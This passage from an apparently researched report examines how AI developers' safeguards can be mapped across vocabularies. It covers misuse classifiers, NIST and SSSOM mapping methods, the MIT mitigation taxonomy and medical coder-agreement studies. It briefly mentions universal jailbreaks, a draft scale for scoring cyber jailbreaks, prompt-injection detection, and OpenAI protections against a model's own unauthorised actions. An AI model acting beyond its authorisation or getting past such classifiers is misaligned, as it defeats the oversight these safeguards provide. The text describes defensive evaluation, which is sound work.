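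The entries in the last column are too different to match any pair on strength. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. This is useful evidence about one event, but it cannot be compared with a fall in fallbacks or a score on a set of test questions. The Forum credits Constitutional Classifiers with withstanding universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, through thousands of hours of human red teaming. That evidence is stronger, but it comes from an earlier version of the technique and may not apply to the classifier that Anthropic retrained in August.

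A shared scale would help, and Anthropic has drafted one for cyber jailbreaks, with levels from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. It counts only help beyond what attackers' existing tools provide, so these scores, like measures of uplift, are comparable only if the assessors used the same baseline.

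The other columns do support some matches. The next table uses the W3C relations, in which the label describes the target.

| Source | Target | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology classifiers | Forum, detection and intervention | Broad match | The Forum's category also covers other harms, human review, and checks that only flag |
| OpenAI, Astra monitoring | Forum, detection and intervention | Broad match | The category also covers harms outside cybersecurity and checks that run after the event |
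| Google, ShieldGemma | Forum, detection and intervention | Broad match | The category includes the response to a detection, which ShieldGemma leaves to its operator |
| Anthropic, cyber classifiers | OpenAI, Astra protections and monitoring | Related match | Both deal with cyber misuse by users, but OpenAI's measures also deal with the model's own unauthorised actions |
| Anthropic, biology classifiers | Google, ShieldGemma | Related match | Both are custom-trained, but one switches the user to another model and the other gives a prediction |
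| OpenAI, Astra protections and monitoring | Google, ShieldGemma | Related match | One is a set of working protections, and the other is a part that could go into such a set |

All three developers' safeguards fit under the Forum's category, but none is an exact or close match for another developer's. Anthropic's classifiers and ShieldGemma would be a close match if judged only by mechanism, because both are language models trained to sort text. Anthropic's cyber classifiers and OpenAI's misuse protections would be a close match if judged only by purpose. The OpenAI rows are the least certain because they group several protections together, and a more detailed description of each could justify a closer match.

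The two safeguards in the fourth row overlap, and each probably covers something the other lacks. W3C has no relation for partial overlap, so "related match" has to cover both this case and things that are related without overlapping.

### Recording why two terms match

In NIST's method for mapping security documents, Scarfone and colleagues use five relations from set theory. Concept A can be equal to concept B, be a subset or superset of it, intersect (overlap) with it, or be unrelated to it. "Subset" corresponds to a broad match and "superset" to a narrow one. Under this scheme, Anthropic's cyber classifiers and OpenAI's protections intersect.

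The analyst also has to give a rationale, which states in what way the two concepts are similar. NIST allows three kinds: a syntactic rationale is based on the wording, a semantic one on the meaning, and a functional one on the results of carrying out the measures.

Whether two safeguards count as the same can depend on the rationale for comparing them. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework requires organisations to manage identities and credentials for authorised "devices, users and processes". Its Privacy Framework has an almost identical rule for "individuals, processes, and devices". The two rules intersect syntactically, because each contains a word that the other lacks. They are semantically equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the same in their own documents, and NIST records them as equal on this basis in its published mapping. If "users" were a narrower group, the first rule would be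 a subset of the second. An analyst may record several mappings for one pair, each with its own rationale.

NIST's three rationales cover only part of what matters for safeguards. The functional rationale comes closest to comparing mechanism and purpose, but two filters that block weapons requests could count as functionally equal even if one misses far more requests than the other. An analyst would have to add a rationale for measured strength and record the test used to measure it.

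NIST has another style of mapping for measures that help to achieve one another. One measure may be an example of how to achieve a second, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. This style suits cases where it isn't useful to ask whether two measures are the same. Checking a scientist's identity is nothing like running a biology classifier, but a developer has to do it before it can safely relax the classifier for that scientist. Recording that the check "precedes" the relaxed access is more useful than recording a weak match between the check and the classifier.

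Before starting, analysts should also write down who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of concept it covers, which direction it runs, and how complete it will be. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a sample first. Their review reduces the effect of one person's bias and can show that the chosen relations do not suit the material.

Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2021) describe a format for storing mappings between terms in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*. An ontology is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. The team designed SSSOM because people often published mappings as two columns of terms, without recording how the terms were related or who had matched them.

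Each row in an SSSOM table describes one mapping and must give the source, the target, the relation and a justification, which is the method behind the match, such as a person's judgment or a software comparison of labels. The author, reviewer, date, tool, document versions and confidence are optional. An SSSOM example maps "apple" in one food list to "apple (whole)" in another. It records an exact match that a named person made by hand, with a confidence of 0.95, and includes a comment about a possible alternative for sliced apples.

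A record of one mapping from the classifier crosswalk might look like this. The people, date and confidence figure are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Anthropic, cyber classifiers |
| Source version | Fable 5 |
| Target | OpenAI, misuse protections and monitoring |
| Target version | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Relation | Related match |
| Justification | Judgment by a person |
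| Author and reviewer | Analyst A, analyst B |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |
| Confidence | 0.7 |
| Comment | Compared harms and responses. The measures overlap. No shared test of strength. |

The confidence figure means analyst A is 70% sure that "related match" is the right relation. It doesn't measure how similar the safeguards are, so an analyst could be 99% sure that two safeguards have almost nothing in common.

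Software can draw false conclusions from correct links if the links don't record how the terms are related. Matentzoglu and colleagues give an example from OxO, a European service that finds matching biological terms by following links between databases. A search for "free limb" that follows one link finds one suitable match, "limb". Following two links adds seven more terms. Some are suitable, but one is obsolete and another is "extremities", which usually means hands or feet. OxO did not record whether a link was exact or only related, so it had no basis for stopping.

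SSSOM treats every mapping as always true, which limits its use for safeguards. Matentzoglu and colleagues note that doctors may need to swap two clinical terms only if the patient is an adult woman. Similarly, two companies' biology misuse classifiers might match for the general public but not for verified scientists. An analyst can define a special relation that includes the condition, but other people's software may not support it. A note in the comment field is simpler, but software will probably ignore it.

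### What IBM's AI Risk Atlas maps

IBM already uses SSSOM for AI, though mainly to map risks rather than developers' safeguards. Its AI Risk Atlas is a taxonomy of what can go wrong with AI systems, such as false output or bias. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the taxonomy along with open-source software that links it to other risk taxonomies and stores the links in SSSOM files. By 2026, the software included nine taxonomies, among them those of NIST and MIT (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Atlas Nexus*).

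IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, a guide for people adding their own mappings, includes a sample row that links "Violent Crimes" to the Atlas's "Harmful output" as a related match. The row also gives the author, the date and a justification, in this case that a person made the match. The sample rows have no confidence figure. Software can also propose matches by comparing the meanings of two descriptions numerically or by asking a language model whether two risks might be related. IBM calls human verification of the results "essential".

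The Atlas's pages can be less precise than its stored format allows. Bagehorn and colleagues show its page on hallucination, the production of false content. Under "Related Risks", the page lists both "Confabulation" from NIST and "Overreliance" from OWASP, a software security organisation. Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination. Overreliance, in its ordinary sense, means trusting a model too much, which can make hallucinations more harmful but is a different problem. The page doesn't tell the reader that one is a near-synonym and the other a separate problem.

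The software also links risks to safeguards, so a user who looks up a risk can find several measures against it. Some are detectors, including IBM's own Granite Guardian, which checks for problems such as social bias and attempts to slip malicious instructions into a prompt. Others are actions recommended in NIST's guidance.

These links are based only on the threat test. If a detector and a staff training course both appear under "hallucination", they address the same risk, but nobody has compared how they work or how well they work. IBM's project shows that analysts can maintain typed, attributed mappings between AI taxonomies and publish them in a standard format. It has not yet tried the harder task of deciding whether one developer's classifier matches another's.

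### What the extra detail is worth, and what it costs

As Scarfone and colleagues point out, anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a bare crosswalk by deleting the relations. Restoring them means reading the original documents again. Merging labels also loses detail. An analyst could use the classifier table to produce a list with "misuse classifier: yes" for every company, but the list wouldn't show that Fable 5 switches users to a weaker model, or that ShieldGemma leaves the response to its operator.

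The record also lets readers reject matches they disagree with. A biosecurity expert who thinks that only measured strength should count can discard every match based only on purpose. Someone who distrusts automatic matching can keep only the rows that a person has reviewed. With a single merged label, both would have to accept the original analyst's choice of test or redo the matching.

The main burden is labour, which grows quickly if analysts compare developers directly. METR's comparison of safety frameworks covers twelve companies, which form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If each company had 20 safeguards, every pair would involve 20 × 20 = 400 possible matches, or 26,400 in all. Mapping each company to a common list of 20 categories would reduce this to 12 × 400 = 4,800. A revision by one company would then affect one mapping instead of eleven. However, two safeguards can be matched through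 a common list only if both exactly match the same category, and the three developers' safeguards above have only broad matches.

Analysts can skip most of the possible matches because the safeguards have little to do with each other, as with a biology filter and a whistleblower policy. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording the strongest direct relationships and warn that mapping a document's thousand smallest items may take more time than it is worth. This suggests concentrating on the few safeguards that a buyer or regulator relies on.

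Even a short crosswalk needs regular review. In June 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5, which described a safeguard for requests to help build advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original description, in which the safeguard limited Claude's effectiveness without the user being able to see it. Two days after publication, Anthropic revised the card because the safeguard now made the system fall back to an Opus model. The safeguard's purpose was the same, but a crosswalk written the day before the revision would have given the wrong mechanism.

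Anthropic's biology classifiers changed in August, and in September the safeguards on Fable 5.1 began to allow vulnerability discovery in source code, according to Anthropic. An analyst tracking Anthropic alone would have had to check the record three times in under three months. The target vocabulary can change too. IBM's Atlas sorted risks into four groups in 2025, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists a fifth, for risks from AI agents. Someone who found no good match for an agent risk in 2025 might find one now.

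Version numbers and dates let an analyst see which rows are out of date, so only those need rechecking. It also helps to record when no match was found, because a blank cell could mean either that two safeguards have nothing in common or that nobody has compared them. SSSOM has an entry, "no term found", for a source term with no counterpart in the target vocabulary, so analysts can reserve blank cells for comparisons they haven't made yet.

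## What happened when researchers sorted safeguards into one taxonomy?

With a common list of categories, analysts don't have to compare every developer with every other. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Alexander Saeri and six colleagues, most of them at MIT or the University of Queensland, built such a list from 13 published documents. They extracted 831 safeguards and sorted 815 of them (98%) into four categories and 23 subcategories.

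The high figure shows that one taxonomy can cover almost everything these documents recommend. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards within a subcategory are similar, or that the taxonomy would fit the terms developers use.

### How the MIT team built its taxonomy

The team started from documents it already knew, followed their references, and searched for work by prominent authors and organisations. It chose 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 that each proposed a structured list of safeguards. They include the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, guidance from NIST and the UK government, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, several research papers, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

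To qualify, an entry had to be "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". The team recorded a name and a description for each one, in the document's own words where possible. After extracting the entries from four documents, it tried five ways of grouping them:

- by stage of risk management, such as identifying or assessing a risk
- by stage in the life of an AI system, from design to use
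- by who designs, carries out or enforces the safeguard, or feels its effects
- by the risk it addresses
- by whether it acts on the technology or on people's behaviour

Combining life-cycle stages with the division between technology and people fit the most entries. The team then looked for entries that didn't fit, changed the taxonomy to make room for them, and tried the new version on another document. It did this three times before sorting the remaining entries.

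| Category | Examples | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Ethics boards, whistleblower policies | 248 | 30% |
| Technical and security | Protection of model weights, filters | 101 | 12% |
| Operational processes | Testing, access rules, monitoring after release | 295 | 36% |
| Transparency and accountability | Model documentation, incident reports | 171 | 21% |
| Not placed | Safety culture, avoiding hype | 16 | 2% |

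A taxonomy's structure determines which safeguards are grouped together. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons and an identity check for biologists guard against the same misuse, so a taxonomy based on risks could group them together. But in the MIT taxonomy, the filter is a technical safeguard and the identity check is an operational process. The team thinks the other structures could also be useful.

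The researchers had planned to rely heavily on language models. Partway through, they found that the models had missed some safeguards, combined others and occasionally invented new ones, according to the July 2025 draft of *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. They then checked the database against the original documents by hand. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, because a researcher reviewed every suggestion. All the models dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these results are poor evidence about current models.

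### The entries that did not fit

The 16 unplaced entries came from eight of the documents. Three concern working conditions more than particular actions: a safety-first culture, a company's attitude to risk, and collaboration between disciplines. Four are ordinary engineering or quality management, such as building infrastructure that can grow. Another five are activities that involve people outside the company, such as testifying to policymakers, supporting independent safety research and avoiding hype.

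Two more entries are very general. One recommends risk controls throughout a system's life and gives auditing, red teaming and staged release as examples. Each example has a place in the taxonomy, but the entry covers all three. The remaining two entries are an AI literacy training programme and a way of designing models so that modifying them for malicious purposes costs too much.

The last of these is surprising, because the taxonomy has a subcategory, "Model Safety Engineering", for technical methods that protect models against exploitation. The team doesn't explain why it didn't put the entry there, and another researcher might well have done so.

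Safety culture is harder to classify. The team acknowledges that a taxonomy of actions favours what people can observe, even though culture may affect how well a company carries out everything else. Two developers could have identical entries in every subcategory but differ greatly in whether their staff feel able to report a problem.

### Two very broad subcategories

Risk management and testing together make up 252 entries, or 30% of the total. All 13 documents discuss risk management, but they define it differently. The 125 entries in the risk management subcategory include judging whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, analysing how a system's parts could interact dangerously, and updating the checks a company makes before it buys a generative AI product.

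The team cites an earlier survey of experts on 50 safety practices, in which "enterprise risk management" drew the most "I don't know" answers, at 26%. The team warns that an organisation could do almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk and call it risk management. In July 2025 the team was considering whether to separate risk assessment from risk reduction, but the December version still has a single subcategory.

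The team also found that "red teaming" refers to different people, actions and ways of reducing risk, much as it does in the developers' own documents. The taxonomy puts all these meanings under "Testing & Auditing", along with outside audits, penetration tests, evaluations of dangerous capabilities and bug bounties, so a company that pays strangers to report flaws would have the same entry as one that hires auditors.

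The July draft suggests dividing this subcategory by when the testing happens, who does it, or what it assesses. Dividing it by what testers assess would at least separate tests of a model's abilities from checks that the company follows its own rules.

### What the counts measure

The team describes its 831 entries as distinct, but the counts for the 13 documents add up to 831. A safeguard that appears in two documents therefore counts twice, so the number of different safeguards, which nobody has published, must be lower.

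The documents also vary in length. NIST's profile for generative AI supplies 203 entries and the UK government's guidance supplies 170, which together make up 45% of the database, while the California bill supplies ten. The category shares therefore depend partly on how finely the longest documents divide their advice.

Suppose two documents both recommend testing and filtering. One lists each once. The other lists filtering once but splits testing into four entries, for bias, security, toxic language and dangerous abilities. Testing then accounts for five of the seven entries, or 71%. If the second document had listed testing once, the share would be 50%, although the advice would be the same.

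Counting the documents that mention a safeguard avoids this problem, and it changes the order.

| Subcategory | Entries | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 11 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
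| Conflict of interest protections | 8 | 3 |

Data governance has almost twice as many entries as incident reporting, but fewer documents mention it. Whistleblower protection has only ten entries, yet it appears in as many documents as data governance. The team stresses that neither column measures importance. The published figures also contain a small error, because the six transparency subcategories add up to 173 but the category total is 171.

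The 98% figure also warrants caution because the researchers changed the categories to fit entries that didn't match, then counted many of those entries as successes. They give no separate figure for documents they first saw after settling the categories. Broad categories also make a high figure easy to reach, since a taxonomy with the single category "safeguards" would score 100%. The July draft says the team aimed for breadth even though this made the taxonomy less coherent.

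The choice of documents is a more serious limitation for anyone merging developers' vocabularies, because none of the 13 is a developer's own framework. They cover company practice only secondhand, for instance through a scorecard that grades six AI companies. The team therefore never had to fit a term like Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Level" into the taxonomy.

Anthropic's "ASL-3 protections" range from classifiers to bug bounties, and would fall into at least five subcategories across three of the MIT taxonomy's four categories. An analyst could classify each measure separately, but would lose Anthropic's promise about how strong the protections are as a whole.

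### Different methods in one subcategory

"Model Alignment" covers technical methods for getting a model to follow human values and intentions. The taxonomy's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, lists three training methods among its examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model on people's ratings, then uses it to guide further training. Direct preference optimization omits the second model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In constitutional AI training, a model judges answers against written principles, which replaces much of the human rating.

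These methods can fail for different reasons. One developer's raters may reward flattering answers, while another's written principles may overlook a kind of harm. A table with a "Model Alignment" column would show the same entry for both developers, and that entry would not change if a developer replaced one method with another.

The taxonomy has seven subcategories for governance but only four for technical safeguards, because its sources rarely mention alignment. The July draft highlights this gap because alignment is important for catastrophic risks.

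A single safeguard can also fit several subcategories. The examples under "Model Safety Engineering" include filters for a model's inputs and outputs. "Content Safety Controls" includes detection of prohibited content, and "Post-deployment Monitoring" includes automated misuse detection. A misuse classifier could reasonably go in any of the three. If an analyst put Anthropic's classifier in one and OpenAI's in another, the companies would appear to differ more than they do.

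Coder agreement would show how often this happens, but the MIT team doesn't report it. The team says several members cross-checked the classifications for consistency. The reviewers also saw a language model's suggestion, with reasons, before accepting or changing it, so two reviewers might agree partly because they had read the same suggestion.

### The case for a common frame of reference

The team mainly argues that developers, regulators, buyers and researchers need to coordinate, which is difficult while every document uses its own jargon and has different gaps. People also waste effort reinventing safeguards that others have already described under another name. The team quotes a US–EU council that called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for managing AI risk across borders.

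With the taxonomy, someone who wants to know what the 13 documents recommend on whistleblowers can go straight to ten entries from seven of them. Each entry links to its source and, where possible, keeps the original name and description, so readers can see how measures in the same category differ. Those differences are lost only if someone copies the category labels without the entries.

The team also expects regulators to use the subcategories to turn a vague duty, such as implementing "appropriate risk controls", into something they can check. Auditors could divide a large review into parts, and researchers could look for neglected subjects. For these purposes, related safeguards only have to be easy to find together, so a broad match in a crosswalk is enough.

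Comparing how well two developers protect against a particular risk requires more information than the taxonomy provides. Only seven of the 13 documents explicitly state which risks their safeguards address, and four don't link safeguards to risks. The team calls mapping safeguards to risks a critical next step. It also acknowledges that the taxonomy doesn't evaluate how well safeguards work, what they cost or how they affect one another.

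MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces a mapping of a much larger collection, over 1,000 governance documents, to taxonomies of risks, actors, industries, life-cycle stages and other subjects. It doesn't list the mitigation taxonomy among them, so it offers no new test of the 23 subcategories.

### What news reports added

Other researchers have tested the subcategories on news articles about AI incidents. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started with 9,705 articles from three incident databases. A language model searched them for responses to the incidents by companies, courts or others, and found at least one in 6,902 articles. The team classified 6,893 of these articles, with up to five labels each, for a total of 23,994 labels.

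Popchanovska and colleagues added four categories to the MIT taxonomy: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory actions, financial and market measures, and avoidance and denial. They also added subcategories for investigating incidents and for training and support. The taxonomy grew from 23 subcategories to 32, and the nine new ones received 40% of the labels.

In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The new taxonomy classifies the order as a regulatory action and the block as a limit on use. The MIT taxonomy has categories for a company's compliance programme and its rules on access, but none for the regulator's action.

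Popchanovska and colleagues point out that journalists report lawsuits and fines much more often than they report that a company has retrained a model. The 40% share therefore doesn't mean that the MIT taxonomy misses 40% of safeguards. An early version of their paper described the result as a 67% increase in coverage, which is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones (9,629 / 14,365). The revised version explains that the labels show how often the news reports a type of response, not how much the taxonomy grew.

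Some of the additions also overlap with existing categories. The MIT taxonomy lists emergency shutdowns under incident response, while the new one classes the shutdown as a restriction and restoring service as incident response. Popchanovska and colleagues accept that this is a finer division of an existing category. The legal and financial categories are new, but they mostly cover what courts, regulators and markets do to a company. Denial doesn't reduce risk, so it fails MIT's definition of a mitigation. The team includes it to fully describe how companies react, and now calls the result a "Risk Response Taxonomy". Someone mapping developers' safeguards would have more use for the finer divisions than for the court orders and denials.

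The same project provides some of the evidence on coder agreement that the MIT study lacks. Two people independently labelled 300 of the records. Between them they used 1,417 labels, counted record by record, and agreed on 931, or 66%. Their complete sets of labels were identical for only 81 records. The agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but it was only 0.17 for conflict of interest protections.

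The two people saw the names of the subcategories but not their definitions, so the result measures how consistently people interpret the names. Definitions might have improved it. The result is still useful because readers of a table comparing developers may also see only the names.

### Two fields with separate lists

The MIT team combined advice from many traditions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, instead made separate lists of strategies for AI safety and AI ethics. They examined 3,555 research papers, split almost evenly between the two fields. The ethics list has 79 detailed strategies in nine groups, and the safety list has 70 in eight. One of the researchers then labelled the papers twice, first with the list for the paper's own field and then with both lists together.

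The second labelling showed that ethics and safety researchers both study how to learn human values, prevent misuse, govern AI and explain what models do. But they do different work under these shared headings. On governance, ethics researchers mostly ask who is liable and accountable, while safety researchers are more concerned with whether systems are robust and reliable. On explanation, ethics researchers have studied whether people can understand and act on automated decisions about them, while safety researchers have concentrated on models' inner workings.

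A merged category called "explaining AI" would help a reader find both kinds of work. But it would also suggest that a company that can trace a calculation inside its model can tell a rejected loan applicant what to change. Keeping two lists and recording where they overlap lets readers see how the two kinds of work are connected and how they differ.

The lists are also much more detailed than MIT's. The safety list has a separate strategy for learning preferences from human feedback, which is one of several examples in MIT's "Model Alignment". People applying the labels have more room to disagree with 149 strategies than with 23 subcategories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh can't show how much more, because only one person applied the labels, using titles and abstracts alone. They also studied research papers, which describe methods that developers may never adopt.

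### What children's safety added

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, sorted safeguards from 100 studies of children, teenagers and AI. They started with MIT's 23 subcategories and found six groups of safeguards that matched none of them. One group adapts explanations and safeguards to a child's age. The other five limit how much help a child gets with schoolwork, make it easier to stop talking to an AI companion, teach AI literacy, let children and families control consent, and give teachers resources and a say in decisions.

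Saha and colleagues attribute the gaps to MIT's focus on what an organisation can do to its model, data and governance. Many safeguards for children depend instead on relationships with parents and teachers. The MIT team had already encountered one of these gaps, as its 16 unplaced entries included a literacy programme. Popchanovska and colleagues also had to add a subcategory for training.

Four MIT subcategories stayed empty, including model alignment and model security. The researchers in the 100 studies generally took the model as given and worked on what surrounds it. An empty subcategory may therefore reflect who wrote the sources, and it doesn't prove that nobody uses the safeguard.

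Saha and colleagues also note that the MIT taxonomy doesn't record maturity, meaning whether a safeguard is only an idea or has been built and tested. A proposal and a tested safeguard of the same type would therefore have the same label. When Saha and colleagues added maturity themselves, they found that 24 of the 52 safeguards they had identified were only proposals, one was at the design stage, 14 were in place and 13 had been evaluated. News reports cause a similar problem because journalists often describe a company's promises in the same terms as its completed actions, and Popchanovska and colleagues labelled both alike.

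Even the label "evaluated" needs explaining, because Saha and colleagues found that evaluations often measured technical performance and not whether children came to less harm. In one case, classifiers for sexual risk that were trained on conversations with adults posing as minors performed poorly on young people's real private conversations on Instagram. A maturity column would need to state what the evaluators tested and on whom.

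The two extensions of the MIT taxonomy don't match each other either. One of OpenAI's responses to criticism of how ChatGPT treats distressed users was to add reminders to take a break. Popchanovska and colleagues cite this as an example of restricting a system's features. Under Saha and colleagues' scheme, the reminders would probably belong with designs that help young people disengage from an AI companion. An analyst who used one extension for OpenAI and the other for a competitor could record the same reminder as two different safeguards.

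## How accurately can people and software match terms?

Two experts who map the same terms independently often choose different targets. In medical trials, coders have agreed on between a third and 83% of the terms. Software reaches an F-measure of 0.94 when both vocabularies use the same technical names. It does much worse when the names are loose, or when one term corresponds to a combination of others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside AI.

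### Two medical vocabularies

ICD-10 is the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which members of the World Health Organization have used since 1994 to count illnesses and causes of death. Because it is designed for counting, each disease has only one place in it. Gout could go under arthritis or metabolic disorders, but not both, as Vikström, Skånér and colleagues note in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (2007). Some categories have "exclude" notes that assign particular conditions to different categories. Categories whose names begin with "other" hold conditions that have no category of their own.

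SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for patient records, is much more detailed than ICD-10. By 2007 it had more than 300,000 concepts, and a concept can belong to several groups at once. For example, "noise effects on inner ear" is both an ear finding and an effect of physical force. SNOMED CT has no "exclude" notes and hardly any concepts that begin with "other". Someone mapping ICD-10 to SNOMED CT has to match categories defined partly by what they exclude to concepts that aren't defined that way.

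### How written rules changed the results

Vikström and colleagues mapped the 972 categories of a Swedish primary care version of ICD-10 to SNOMED CT. Of these, 361 combined several ICD-10 categories. Two of the researchers, a doctor and a health informatics specialist, independently interpreted each category, chose one SNOMED CT concept or none, and judged whether the match was complete or partial. They worked in three rounds, each covering a random third of the categories, and agreed on new rules between rounds.

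The people matching ICD-10 categories to SNOMED CT concepts began with two rules. They had to consider the entries around a category, not just its name, and avoid concepts that SNOMED CT labels "limited" because they come from administrative classifications. Many of these concepts had exactly the same wording as an ICD-10 category, so the second rule excluded some matches that looked right.

Later rules covered cases where the two coders had disagreed. If SNOMED CT had both a disease and a tissue change called "malignant lymphoma", the coders were to choose the disease. If no concept covered a whole category, they were to match the first thing the category named, so "other disorders of kidney and ureter" was matched to "disorder of kidney". That rule makes coders more consistent but not more accurate, because the match still leaves out the ureter.

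| Round | Categories | Same concept chosen | Agreement on single categories | Agreement on bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 323 | 69% | 76% | 58% |
| B | 326 | 78% | 82% | 70% |
| C | 323 | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| All | 972 | 77% | 82% | 68% |

The improvement from round A to round C is too large to be due to chance. Round C contained fewer bundles, but agreement would still have been just under 83% with round A's mix. Practice is harder to rule out, because the coders knew both vocabularies better by the end and there was no comparison pair working without the new rules. The last increase, from 78% to 83%, was not statistically significant, so further rules might have added little.

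The coders disagreed on 226 categories. Only 28 disagreements came from slips, such as overlooking the word "acute", and the team attributed the other 198 to the vocabularies. For "ischaemic chest pain", one coder chose the concept of that name and the other chose angina. SNOMED CT lists a tic both as a finding and as a disorder, and each coder picked a different one. Agreement was only 23% in the ICD-10 chapter on reasons other than illness for contact with health services. One category there, "Person consulting for explanation of investigation findings", could describe a person, a patient or an appointment.

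The coders also rated how complete each match was. They gave the same rating to 89% of the matches, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.49. Each coder rated well over 80% of the matches as complete, so they would have agreed about three quarters of the time even if they had assigned their ratings at random in the same proportions. Two people can therefore agree fairly reliably on the target but much less reliably on whether the match is complete. Among the partial matches, each coder found that at least 60% of the targets were narrower than the source.

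### What experts get wrong

*Evaluating alignment quality between iconic language and reference terminologies using similarity metrics* (Griffon, Kerdelhué and colleagues, 2014) studies a set of medical icons that doctors can read at a glance. The icon for kidney failure combines a kidney, a downward arrow for reduced function, and red for a current condition. A medical librarian matched icons to MeSH, the subject headings for medical literature, and a doctor in training matched them to ICD-10. The team then used UMLS, an American database that links medical vocabularies, to find pairs of MeSH and ICD-10 entries with the same meaning. Ideally, both entries in a pair would have had the same icon.

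Agreement was 74.2% in the 528 cases in which the librarian had chosen the icon by hand, and 60.5% in another 1,078 cases in which the MeSH entry had inherited the icon of a broader heading.

Many of the differences were small. For subacute thyroiditis, the librarian's icon showed a disease of the endocrine system, while the doctor's showed an inflamed thyroid. Griffon and colleagues gave partial credit by doubling the number of shared components and dividing by the total in both icons. These icons had three and four components and shared two, so they scored (2 × 2) / (3 + 4) = 0.57. The average for the hand-picked icons was 0.93, which implies an average of about 0.73 for the pairs that differed.

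The two experts then reviewed 35 of their disagreements. At least one expert had made an error in 60% of them, usually by choosing an icon that was correct but less precise than the other expert's. Another 31% arose because UMLS had linked entries that didn't mean quite the same thing. The icons themselves caused the rest. Because the sample is so small, the true share of disagreements involving expert error could be anywhere from 44% to 76%. The experts were also judging their own work.

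In the Swedish trial, slips explained only 12% of the disagreements. Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what each team counted as an error. Griffon and colleagues treated a vague choice as the expert's error, while Vikström and colleagues attributed disagreements to SNOMED CT offering several similar concepts. Two people often choose concepts at different levels of detail, and a crosswalk with only a "match" column would not show that difference.

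### Agreement between separate organisations

The Swedish coders trained and wrote their rules together. Coders in separate organisations do worse. In *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) asked three professional coding companies to express the main idea of each of 319 questions and answers from rare-disease studies in SNOMED CT. The researchers found no significant agreement among the companies, even under a very liberal definition.

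SNOMED CT lets coders combine concepts, so two codings can look different but mean the same thing. In *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding*, Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008) checked for such matches by using software to convert each company's codings to a standard form. No two companies had equivalent codings for more than 33% of the items. The software could relate the codings in about half of the comparisons, mostly because one was broader than the other.

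In an earlier study that Vikström and colleagues cite, combining concepts raised the share of common patient problems that SNOMED CT could express from 51% to 92%. But it also gives coders more ways to write the same thing. The Swedish team didn't allow combinations because using them properly takes advanced knowledge. That restriction may be one reason its coders agreed more often.

Even the search tool can affect how often coders agree. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* describes a trial by Chiang and colleagues in which three physicians coded with two SNOMED CT browsers. All three agreed on 44% of the codes with one browser and 53% with the other.

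Most of these trials concern diseases and symptoms, but safeguards are actions, so a study of nursing activities is a closer comparison. *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System* (Block, Currie and colleagues, 2019) mapped 187 community nursing activities to a draft World Health Organization classification of health interventions. The draft had over 7,000 entries, each describing an intervention by its target, action and means. Two coders working independently agreed on only 47% of the terms. For "counselling patient", one chose "counselling, not elsewhere classified" and the other found no match.

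The coders then discussed every difference until they agreed, so the method guaranteed the final figure of 100%.

| Final result | Nursing terms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 42 | 23% |
| Target broader | 100 | 53% |
| Target narrower | 9 | 5% |
| No match | 36 | 19% |

Block and colleagues report that the classification represented 81% of the nursing terms, but only 42 of those 151 matches were equivalent. "Administering vaccine" was matched to "other immunization, not elsewhere classified", which would be little help in counting vaccinations. "Caregiver" was difficult to match because the classification lists family, friends, neighbours and others, any of whom may or may not be caregivers.

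### Disagreement and error

When two coders choose different targets, both choices may be good enough. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) had two rheumatologists and a commercial program assign SNOMED CT codes to diagnoses in the same hospital letters. A panel of clinicians then agreed on the correct codes for 102 of the diagnoses.

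The two rheumatologists chose the same code only about three-quarters of the time, but the panel rated 98% of their codes and 88% of the program's as good or acceptable. This comparison probably favours the rheumatologists, because both sat on the panel and its members could see the rheumatologists' codes while setting the standard. The rheumatologists and the program both did notably better when the text contained a single diagnosis.

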